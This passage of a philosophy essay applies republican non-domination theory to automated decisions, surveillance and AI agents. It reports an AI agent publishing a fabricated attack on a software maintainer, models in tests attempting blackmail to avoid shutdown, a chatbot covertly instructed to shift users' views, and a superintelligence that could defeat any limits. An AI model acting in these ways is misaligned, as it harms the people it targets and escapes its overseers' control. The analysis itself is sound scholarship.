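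The EU's Court of Justice has read the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily, so Article 22 can apply to the agency even if the lender makes the final decision. In February 2025 it ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the firm claims trade secrecy, an authority or a court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

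In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. The proposal would let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which matter more to a republican.

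Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an operator bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the operator what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. But it gives her no right to have the decision changed, so by itself it leaves her in the position of the dictator's well-informed subjects. The article's starting date was 2 August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems have been postponed, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it yet.

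Platform workers have stronger rights under a 2024 directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that automated systems make or support, and have the platform review them. The human who decides may still be one of the bosses whom Muldoon and Raekstad accuse of domination, so workers depend on courts and regulators for a check independent of the platform.

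Republicans would also find it odd that Article 22 is limited to solely automated decisions. If an employee of the company reads the woman's fraud score and thinks about it before freezing her account, the article doesn't apply, even though the company has the same power over her. Republicans want to know whether anyone outside the company can overrule it, which doesn't depend on how many people inside took part.

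All these rights are claims against an organisation the person can name, such as a bank, an employer or a public authority. They are of little use to someone who doesn't know who is running the system, like the volunteer on the matplotlib software project against whom an AI agent published an attack in February 2026.

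## Harassment by AI agents

The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Users download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his first post about the case, that AI coding tools had been flooding the project with poor contributions. The maintainers therefore accepted new code only if a human took part and could show that they understood it. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun, run by an AI agent, submitted a request for a change that would make part of the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

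The project also keeps easy jobs like this one for beginners to learn on. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have turned down the code whoever wrote it.

The agent responded to the closed request by linking to an article on its own blog, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026*. In about 1,100 words, the article accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. The agent had gone through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the quarrel, including "Fight back". It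 published an apology within the same three days, but the attack stayed online.

### How much was the operator's doing?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The operator described the project to Shambaugh as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an AI agent working on a computer with little oversight. The operator switched it between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. It had instructions to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work and blog about it. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act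 more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the agent acted on its own, he is unsure whether the operator gave it a combative personality or it drifted into one, since it could edit the file that described its character.

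Shambaugh's best evidence is a record of the account's activity, which shows that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that one person was running the account by hand, but he acknowledges that it doesn't rule out an operator who sent a single instruction. The apology and the lack of other attacks also seem odd for someone who wanted to cause trouble. But nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story, and the only logs are of what the agent did in public.

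404 Media was more sceptical. Its article *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had been human activity passed off as AI. There is also some experimental evidence against full autonomy. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report that agents on the same software, in the same month, very rarely used its features for acting on their own and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. 75% might therefore be a little high, although MJ Rathbun's operator had made a particular effort to stop it asking.

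Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose which of the three accounts is true, because an agent that attacks people unprompted and an agent that does so on request are both bad. It matters even less to a republican, who is concerned with the capacity to interfere, since on all three accounts somebody could have had another attack published the next day. It matters more for blame, because Pettit holds that interference has to be knowing. If the operator is telling the truth, the operator was careless but did not interfere with Shambaugh. Whether the agent itself could have interfered with him depends on whether it meets the conditions for being a dominating agent.

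### The loss of welfare

The measurable damage was modest. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, and he spent hours over the next day or so on a public reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then ran an article about the case with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. The site is to blame for the false quotations, but on the counterfactual account they still add to the harm done by the attack, because the site would otherwise have had no reason to write about him.

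Under the same account, his gains offset his losses. Sympathetic readers praised his handling of the affair, and one offered to recommend him for jobs. If the publicity ends up helping his career, he may be better off than if the agent had left him alone. The attack would then be a *pro tanto* harm, like the footballer's twisted ankle, but would not harm him overall. A welfare theorist can still condemn the attack, because conduct can be wrong even if it happens to leave the victim better off.

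Expected harm is probably a better guide than the harm Shambaugh suffered, because he was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he had the time and expertise to publish his own account quickly. Someone without those advantages might miss out on a job. Shambaugh imagines an employer asking a chatbot to review his application, and the chatbot finding the attack and reporting that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. An applicant rejected for this reason might never learn why. A welfare calculation would count the loss only if the person doing it knew about it.

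### How common is this?

Estimating expected harm also requires knowing how often such harassment happens, and there is very little evidence about this. In November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He linked only to Shambaugh's case, but he expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common.

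Laboratory evidence shows that agents can behave badly, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks with a group of agents that had email accounts and other tools, and encouraged them to make the agents fail. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or passed libellous claims to one another. The libellous claims are the closest to the matplotlib case. The study was designed to find failures, and its set-up didn't follow the software's own security recommendations.

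AI models had already attempted blackmail in tests. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models in simulated workplaces had tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose extramarital affairs and by leaking confidential information. Shambaugh cites these results as background to his case, and adds that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The tests used models that developers have since replaced, and scenarios designed to elicit blackmail don't measure how often an agent would resort to it while fixing bugs. The agent in Shambaugh's case didn't blackmail him, since it made no threat before it published.

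These cases don't show how common harassment by AI agents is. A victim may not realise the attacker is an AI agent, and someone who gives in to a threat has good reason to keep quiet about it. Shambaugh's case became well known partly because he could investigate and write about it.

### The five questions

The non-domination standard doesn't require knowing how often harassment happens, and it leads to a different assessment. The first of the five questions is who can interfere. The obvious candidate is the operator, who could send the agent instructions or switch it off at any time. Pettit also requires that people know they have this power. The operator may not have heard of Shambaugh until the agent reported the complaints about its attack. From then on, the anonymous operator knew that one short message could make the agent attack him again.

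This power most clearly affected Shambaugh's decision about the code. If maintainers expect an attack whenever they refuse an agent's work, the option of rejecting the code is replaced by a worse one, rejecting it and having their reputation attacked. A bad reputation can also close off jobs and collaborations. But publicly criticising a maintainer's decisions is itself a basic liberty. Few republicans would call it domination if a human contributor had written an angry but honest post about the same refusal. The complaint against MJ Rathbun's post rests on the invented facts and the search through Shambaugh's personal life.

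There were few reliable outside checks on the agent. Shambaugh points out that no central body can shut down such agents, because people run them on their own computers, partly with models that anyone can download. The companies whose models the operator used might have refused to write an attack, but the operator could switch companies. GitHub, the hosting site, was a more promising check. Shambaugh asked its staff to leave the account up as a public record, so the fact that it wasn't deleted doesn't prove that nobody would have helped him. Still, an agent that loses one account can open another elsewhere.

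The question about how difficult it is to leave hardly applies here, because Shambaugh had no relationship with the operator to end, unlike a courier with a platform or a customer with a bank. He could have given up his role in matplotlib, but he would have lost work he cared about, and the article would have stayed online.

He could answer in public, and he did so with some success. He couldn't easily have sued, because a court needs to know whom to summon. The operator eventually came forward, but voluntarily and anonymously.

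This could be called domination because someone the maintainer couldn't identify had power over his reputation, with few outside checks on it. But the agent attacked him only once, he could appeal to his own readers, and he kept his authority over the project. The agent's code was also never accepted, whereas a slave who refused her master's request could not expect her refusal to settle the matter.

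### Does a mugger dominate?

Gädeke raises the same difficulty with a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. If a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination begins when interference does, and republicans lose what was distinctive about their view. Under Pettit's awareness condition, the mugger dominates only the people he could shoot and has noticed. Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains, since the mugger may notice many people and threaten only one.

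That is why she counts power as domination only if social norms and institutions sustain it. She imagines a society that outlaws rape but treats harassment as flirting, so that everyone takes a woman's complaint as part of the game. Any man in that society has lasting power over women, whether or not he uses it, and a woman who avoids one man will meet the same norms with the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a contrasting case, in which a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaver. He has power over the slaver for a few minutes, but it would be strange to call him the dominator when the law still lets other people own him.

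The agent's power over Shambaugh looks much like the mugger's. It came across him because he happened to handle its request, and he had the higher standing within the project. But the operator could attack him from behind a false name because sites let people run agents anonymously. Many volunteers deal with these agents under their real names, and the next maintainer will face the same conditions. Gädeke could count these conditions as the kind of structure she has in mind, but they don't obviously give one social group a higher status than another, as sexist norms do.

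Pettit takes the simpler view that the mugger does dominate his victim. On that view, the operator dominated Shambaugh to some degree for as long as the agent could attack him again and nobody outside could stop it. This seems right about the six days, because if Shambaugh had known that the operator was watching and doing nothing, he would have had reason to be careful about what he said next. But the degree was small, because the operator's power was mainly to publish, and Shambaugh could publish too.

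The modest claim is compatible with both views, so the disagreement matters more for the ambitious claim that domination is the test of serious harm. Robbing someone at gunpoint does them serious harm. If Gädeke is right that a mugger may not dominate his victim, there are serious harms without domination, and the ambitious claim is false. If Pettit is right, the example doesn't refute the claim but gives it little support, because the victim will mostly complain about the fear and the stolen wallet, and saying that she was also briefly dominated adds little.

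### A campaign and a threat

The case for calling the attack domination gets stronger if it doesn't stop. Suppose the agent published a new article about Shambaugh every day, and each took him five hours to check and answer. He would spend 35 hours a week on replies, while the operator would spend almost no time. A commenter on his blog told a similar, unverified story of a stalker who had programmed 300 bots with the commenter's personal information to send insults. The commenter said they had closed whole accounts to get away from the bots.

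A campaign also affects people it doesn't target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomas Wartenberg argued that using power can shape a relationship long afterwards. A worker who has seen the boss fire others may obey without being threatened. A maintainer who has read about Shambaugh may likewise accept an agent's mediocre code to avoid trouble. Nobody attacks her, and she may lose only a few minutes' work, so her loss would barely affect a welfare calculation. A republican would say that she has begun to defer to whoever runs the agents.

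The deference would be explicit if the agent had privately told Shambaugh that it would publish unless he accepted the code. If the threat was credible, it would already be interference. A bank customer who can easily leave has little to fear from a threat to freeze her account, but leaving the project would not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could publish anyway. The most the agent could make him give up is therefore what he would lose from publication. If he would lose 10 units of welfare from publication and personally lose only 1 from accepting bad code, he has a strong reason to give in. Most of the harm would then fall on the people who use the library.

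Having nothing to hide wouldn't necessarily protect him, since the agent can make things up. It could even send an invented accusation to the police, who have powers over him that no blogger has. Shambaugh asks how many people would send $10,000 in bitcoin to keep an affair secret, and how many would pay to stop a false accusation. Giving in wouldn't make him safe either, because whoever holds the material can come back with another demand next month. This power therefore lasts, unlike the mugger's. Gädeke would still ask what sustains it. One answer would be that the law gives victims no way to find or stop the people who threaten them.

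### If everyone had such an agent

If Schmidt is right about the two gunslingers, people would all dominate one another in a world where anyone could send an agent like this against anyone else. Callum Zavos MacRae replied in 2024 that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will but that neither dominates the other. In his view, the wrong of slavery and patriarchy was always unequal status. According to the encyclopedia, others have argued that the gunslingers' power isn't equal.

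Power over reputations would probably be unequal even if everybody had the same software. Whoever publishes first has an advantage, as Shambaugh found when readers who came straight from the agent's blog tended to believe it. Anonymity matters more than publishing first. Shambaugh, who had been trying out a coding agent on his own computer, could perhaps have sent one after the operator, but he didn't know who the operator was. If everyone had such an agent, people who work under their own names would be exposed to anonymous people and could not threaten them in return.

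If both sides were known to each other and equally exposed, they would be much closer to the gunslingers. Each might hold back for fear of the other, and because that fear would be reasonable, they would still fail Pettit's eyeball test. MacRae can agree that this is a bad way to live and deny that it is domination. But if he is right, general insecurity among equals is another serious harm that the ambitious claim leaves out. On Schmidt's use of "domination", a republican can object to the arms race itself, and to any proposal to protect people by giving each person their own agent.

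Both philosophers could support Shambaugh's proposed remedy, which would make agents identify themselves, make operators liable for what their agents do, and oblige platforms to enforce the rules. Victims would then know whom to sue, and operators would have a reason to read an article before their agent published it. Someone would also have to keep a record linking agents to their operators. If a government or platform could consult that record at will, it could identify anonymous critics who had harassed nobody. Requiring a court order to disclose a name would check that power too.

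## Surveillance and hidden influence

Officials with access to a register of who runs which AI agent could look up a critic's name, do nothing with what they find and never tell her. It is hard to say what she would have lost. Roberts (2019), in *Privacy in the Republic*, discusses a similar case, in which someone reads another person's internet browsing history without permission. Suppose a technician who services a schoolteacher's computer reads her history and learns something she would be ashamed for others to know. He tells nobody and does nothing, and she never finds out.

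If welfare consists only of experience, the teacher has lost nothing, because her days feel just as they would have if the technician had never looked. A forecast of harm can include the risk that he will talk one day, but that risk is small if he is reliably discreet. Beate Roessler, a liberal writer, explains the value of privacy by people's need for some control over how they present themselves. She holds that someone who knows she has been exposed starts to see herself through other people's eyes and avoids what they might disapprove of. This explains what is wrong if the teacher finds out, but not if she doesn't.

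Roberts thinks the republican account covers both cases, as he had already claimed in *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015). The technician's knowledge gives him power over the teacher that she doesn't control. He could threaten to tell the headmaster. If he knew whom she feared, he could keep her away from a meeting by mentioning that this person would be there. Whether he uses this power depends on his goodwill, as with the kindly master, and her ignorance doesn't reduce it.

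On this account, the harm depends on what the information can be used for. If the browsing history showed only that the teacher likes crosswords, the technician would have invaded her privacy without gaining any significant power over her. The harm also depends on other people's attitudes and on the law. When Roberts was writing, Singapore could imprison men for up to two years for having sex with men, so a browsing history that revealed a man's sexuality gave its reader far more power there than in a country without such a law.

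David Archard objects that someone who is afraid to act merely because others know her secrets has "a weak personality", and that her own nature holds her back. Roberts replies with evidence that people value privacy highly. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, respondents ranked it first among seven social and civil rights issues. This shows that the worry is common, but Archard could reply that the weakness is common too. A better reply to Archard is that the republican complaint doesn't depend on anyone being inhibited, since a teacher brave enough to defy a blackmailer is still exposed to blackmail.

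### Data sent to a distant galaxy

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher imagines that all surveillance data went to a distant galaxy, where no one could ever use it to govern people. He thinks the debate about surveillance would then be almost moot, though he allows that some people would still see an intrinsic harm in the loss of privacy.

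Republicans should agree with him that nobody would be dominated. The recipients might know everything about the teacher, but they couldn't remove, replace or misrepresent any of her options. If the collector keeps a copy on Earth that it can search whenever it likes, it has power over her. If the copy is in a vault that opens only on a court's order, the court is a check on that power. Watching therefore dominates people only when the watcher, or someone the watcher can tell, can act on what it learns. The teacher might still reasonably object to strangers in another galaxy watching her undress, but her complaint wouldn't be about domination.

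Danaher's essay is mainly about an article by Hoye and Monaghan, who take the stronger view that indiscriminate mass surveillance by a state is dominating in itself. They argue that citizens have to ingratiate themselves with the watchers by following unwritten norms of fear and suspicion. This is plausible where people suspect that someone is watching, but it doesn't cover the teacher, who suspects nothing. Hoye and Monaghan also think that surveillance is "functionally agentless", because so many agencies and companies take part, and so secretly, that no single one matters. If they are right, Pettit's theory would need to change, since it holds that only agents dominate. Danaher is unconvinced, because organisations can be agents too. An agency that can search fifty companies' databases is easy enough to identify as a holder of power, even though it didn't collect the data.

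### Is gathering information interference?

*Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere* (Stahl, 2016) makes the most direct challenge to the republican account of privacy. Stahl's main example is TEMPORA, a programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The British agency GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables, stored everything that passed through them for several days, and kept some of it for longer. Stahl points out that even an agency with all the information it needs to interfere with someone may be unable to do so, because other people or institutions can stop it. A strong system of constitutional rights, for example, could prevent the interference. He concludes that if nothing stops the agency, it is the lack of constraints that dominates people, not the surveillance.

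Republicans can accept most of this. Gathering information is not interference in Pettit's sense, since copying the teacher's emails leaves all her options as they were. But it contributes to a capacity to interfere, much as copying her house key would. A stranger's copy of her key would reasonably concern her even though burglary is illegal, and how much it should concern her depends on how well the law would stop him from using it.

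Secrecy makes the law less likely to stop a government, because most legal protections start with a complaint and people can't complain about something they don't know has happened. In Russia, for example, remedies for unlawful interception of phone calls were available only to people who could prove their calls had been intercepted. That proof was impossible to get because the authorities didn't have to notify anyone, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Mass surveillance* (2024), a summary of its case law. So the surveillance and the lack of constraints are less separate than Stahl suggests, because secret surveillance disables some of the constraints.

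Stahl himself thinks mass surveillance is wrong for a different reason. He imagines activists who have nothing to hide but who need to discuss among themselves how to address the public. If the government can always listen in, the group no longer controls who takes part in its discussions, and its members can't have the same relationship with one another. This harms the group rather than any one member's liberty, so an account of individual freedom can miss it. The argument is more convincing when the activists suspect that someone is listening, since activists who don't will talk to one another much as before.

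### A law that nobody can prove was used

Courts face a practical version of the teacher's problem when people challenge a secret power but can't show that anyone has used it on them. In Poland, the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked with non-governmental organisations thought it highly likely that the security services were monitoring them, but had no proof. The law didn't require the services to tell people about surveillance, even after it ended. Telecommunications companies had to keep data about everybody's communications for 12 months, and the police and intelligence services could consult it at any time without involving the companies. Under a separate anti-terrorism law, surveillance could run for three months before any independent body reviewed it.

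In May 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found three violations of the right to private life (*Right to respect for private life of applicants*, 2024). It held that the applicants didn't need to prove they were personally at risk, and that the mere existence of the surveillance legislation interfered with their rights. The court uses "interference" more broadly than republicans do, to mean anything that affects a protected right and so needs justifying. The interference it found here is close to what Pettit would call domination.

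Van der Sloot (2018), in *A new approach to the right to privacy*, had already argued that the court was moving in this direction. Traditionally, someone who complained of a breach of privacy had to show a concrete infringement, such as a stranger entering her home. This is often very difficult when the complaint concerns large databases. He thinks that in such cases the court has come to look instead at power relations and the potential for abuse, as republicans recommend. The approach may be older than he implies. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the court already spoke of an interference resulting from surveillance legislation, though it found the German law justified.

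The European Court of Human Rights requires less of governments than a republican might hope. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), which followed Snowden's revelations, it held that intercepting communications in bulk doesn't in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights. But a state must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorise the interception at the outset, and there must be supervision and independent review afterwards. Britain's system failed partly because a government minister authorised the interception.

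Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, think that this approach has made mass surveillance normal. They think the court has largely stopped asking whether such programmes are proportionate, and has given governments procedures to follow if they want their programmes to look lawful. *Domination by default*, a doctoral dissertation, goes further and argues that European privacy rights help make surveillance and domination possible for companies as well as states. The court's procedures would largely satisfy Lovett if they were effective. Pettit would also require the citizens whose messages the state collects to have an equal share in controlling the programme, and a panel of judges that meets in secret doesn't give them one.

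### What AI changes

Until recently, a government that collected everyone's messages couldn't read most of them. To spend five minutes a day on each of ten million people, it would have needed over 100,000 officials working eight hours a day. Duroy and Scheinin observe that digital technology has made it almost cost-free to carry out surveillance that was once impossible or took too much effort. With language models, this applies to reading and summarising messages as well as storing and searching them.

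The labor needed to read people's messages limited what governments could do, regardless of their goodwill, although it was never a legal safeguard. When nobody has time to read a whole store of messages, its owner has power over only a few selected people. Software that can read all of it gives the owner that power over everyone, and the power is more or less ready for use, as Pettit's definition requires. AI may also remove a less obvious check, which is that some of a hundred thousand officials would refuse to take part or would tell a newspaper, as Snowden did. Software will do neither unless someone has designed it to.

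AI also makes it easier to link records that reveal little on their own. Roberts describes how the American retailer Target inferred from purchases of unscented lotion and magnesium supplements that a customer was probably pregnant, and sent her advertisements for baby products. Few people would think to hide a purchase of lotion, so it is hard for people to protect themselves by being careful about what they reveal.

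London's Metropolitan Police have one of the better documented systems for watching the general public. By the force's own count, its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it flags. The force almost immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match. No Act of Parliament specifically covered the technology that year, so the checks came from general laws on data protection, equality and human rights, and from the force's own policy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a similar system in South Wales was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

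A welfare theorist will find little harm to most of the three million people, who walked past a camera and went on with their day. A republican also has little reason to worry about the faces that the police delete, because a deleted record gives nobody power. The watchlist matters more, because if the police can add anyone they like, they have power even over people who have never been near a camera. This discretion was one of the points on which the judges ruled against the South Wales police.

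A dispute in February 2026 was about who may limit what a government does with an AI system. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security threat to the supply chain. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay fiercely critical of both the government and the AI industry, says they banned Anthropic and any business that used its products from government contracts. Rivals, including OpenAI, quickly offered their services, and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military use its model on classified systems.

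Anthropic's refusal was an unreliable outside check on the government. It depended on the company's principles, which its directors could change, and it couldn't protect anyone from surveillance if another supplier was willing to help. If every supplier had refused, the check would have been stronger, but a handful of companies would have decided what an elected government could do. American citizens control those companies even less than they control the government. A republican would prefer a law that limits domestic surveillance no matter who supplies the software.

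### Do people censor themselves?

Surveillance that people know about or merely suspect can change their behavior even if nobody looks at their records. According to a passage in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the feeling of constant observation can damage people's health because they come to feel guilty about thoughts they wouldn't want to express in public. Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers published Snowden's revelations. Reading about terrorism was still legal, so fear of being watched is a likely explanation. But the study was not an experiment, and other events in the news may account for part of the fall.

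In four experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared monitoring by people with monitoring by algorithms. In two of them, with 157 and 117 participants, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or what they believed was an AI system monitored them. Those who thought an AI was watching produced fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomous when monitored by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was much smaller when the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. These experiments didn't test political speech, so they bear only indirectly on political self-censorship. They do suggest that replacing human watchers with software doesn't make people feel freer.

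A welfare theorist can count all these effects, and they may be large when an entire population feels them. But a government could avoid them by keeping its surveillance secret, just as the company could by hiding its power to freeze accounts. On the republican view, that secrecy would make matters worse.

### Steering people without their noticing

Information about people can also help someone to influence them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms dominate their users. The algorithms can shape what users think and do without their noticing. The companies that run them decide how to use this ability, and users can do little to hold those companies to account. Hamilton concludes that users are dominated even if the companies never steer them.

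Hamilton begins with a man who is secretly shopping for an engagement ring and uses a private browser window in case advertisements for rings appear on his partner's devices and ruin the surprise. Nobody has interfered with the man, but Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison seems strained. Hamilton admits that the stakes are low, and the advertising company doesn't know that there is a surprise to ruin. On Pettit's account interference must be knowing, so the man is in much the same position as someone who takes an umbrella in case it rains. It would be different if the company knew about the ring and could threaten to tell his partner.

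Hamilton's argument about beliefs is more serious. He cites a Facebook experiment that changed how positive or negative people's feeds were, which slightly changed the mood of their own posts. He accepts that recent research dispels some fears about social media algorithms, but replies that the algorithms' potential to influence society is enough to compromise freedom. He also accepts that television and newspapers have long had a similar power. He thinks leaving the platforms wouldn't help much, since Google collects data even through email and shared documents, and people who leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users help to elect.

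A republican needs evidence that companies have power but, as Hamilton rightly says, not that they have abused it. If an algorithm could hardly change anyone's mind even when its owner tried, the owner would have little capacity to interfere. An experiment in which someone tries to change minds with an algorithm is therefore a fair test of the claim that companies have this power.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports such an experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The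 others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

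The estimate of 1 point is consistent with no effect, although the broader measure of attitudes shifted slightly. One reason the estimate is so small is that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen a policy that touches on everyday matters such as work and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even so, 40% of the group never saw the policy mentioned. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because even among people who received the covert arguments as a result of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings saw more than twice as many covert arguments, but their views changed no more.

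The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended. In a separate test during the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later, so some of the 21 points would probably have faded too.

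In this experiment, the open conversation had a larger effect than covert steering, the kind of influence republicans have most reason to call domination. Honest argument isn't interference on Pettit's account, since the listener can see what the other party is doing, argue back, or stop listening. Covert steering is closer to manipulation, which he does count as interference, because these users thought the assistant was giving them ordinary help when it had been instructed to change their minds. An open conversation would be more troubling if the chatbot lied, or if people had to talk to it to claim a benefit.

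The result counts against the idea that anyone who controls a popular chatbot can quietly decide what its users think, but it doesn't show that Hamilton's fear is baseless. The researchers kept the covert arguments brief and changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The experiment didn't test feeds that choose what people see for hours every day.

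A small effect on each person could still matter in a close vote. If 49.5% of voters support a policy, a shift of 1 point is enough to pass it. Each voter would have little to complain about, since the company had barely any power over her opinions, but voters together could complain that it had decided the result. This fits Aytac's argument about citizens better than Hamilton's argument about individual users. We can't tell from the experiment how large such a shift would be, because it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way.

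Some influence works by exploiting people's weaknesses rather than by changing their opinions. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a book chapter on algorithms and autonomy, argues that non-domination is only part of freedom. People also need what the philosopher John Christman calls "quality of agency", which includes having desires that are really their own. A system that keeps someone online by provoking anger or addiction can make him less free in this sense, even if the system is under strict public control. Pettit's theory is less useful for judging this harm, because it is about whether anyone has power over his choices and not how he came to make them.

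When a company steers people covertly, others have some chance of catching it. The participants whose chatbot had secret instructions were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors can look for it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. Answers tailored to each user would make such audits harder, but an auditor can at least pose as a user, whereas the teacher has no way of finding out that someone has read her browsing history.

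## A benevolent superintelligence

An auditor who poses as a user can sometimes catch a chatbot steering people, but would have little hope of catching a system much cleverer than the auditor. Writers on AI call a system a superintelligence if it far surpasses humans at almost every kind of thinking. Many of them want such a system to be friendly, meaning that it would care about people and serve their interests. But even if somebody built a friendly superintelligence that cured diseases, ended poverty and let people live much as they liked, nobody could stop it if it ever decided to do otherwise.

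The welfare standard and the republican standard disagree most sharply about a benevolent superintelligence. Suppose a life is worth 50 units of welfare without the superintelligence, 100 with it, and nothing if it turns against people. Anyone who cares only about expected welfare should accept the system if the risk of its turning is below 50%. A welfare theorist can also count security against unchecked power as part of welfare, which lowers the limit. If insecurity reduces the value of life under the friendly system from 100 to 80, the limit falls to 37.5%. Either way, the welfare case for the system gets stronger as it becomes more reliable, whereas on the republican account its reliability doesn't make people any freer.

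### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to explain what would be wrong with that:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whatever they did to prevent it.
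3. Its kindness would make it less likely to use this power, but would not take the power away.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, as a kind owner's pet is unfree.

The claim about freedom is Pettit's, and Sparrow takes the claim about power from the people he is criticising. He calls it "an article of faith" in writing on superintelligence that such a system could outwit any attempt to limit it. He doesn't show that this is true, but he hardly needs to, because anyone who thought we could easily restrain a superintelligence would have less reason to worry about whether it was friendly.

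Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence, even if it interfered only when this was in their interests. A benevolent dictator might show the same restraint, but his subjects would have no protection if he changed his mind. A more promising suggestion is that the system would ask people what they wanted and then do it, like an executive that leaves the decisions to a legislature. Sparrow grants that AI can serve people in this way, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that the powerful must listen to people's reasons and that people must be able to stop them if they don't. Citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so they would have no way to make it keep listening.

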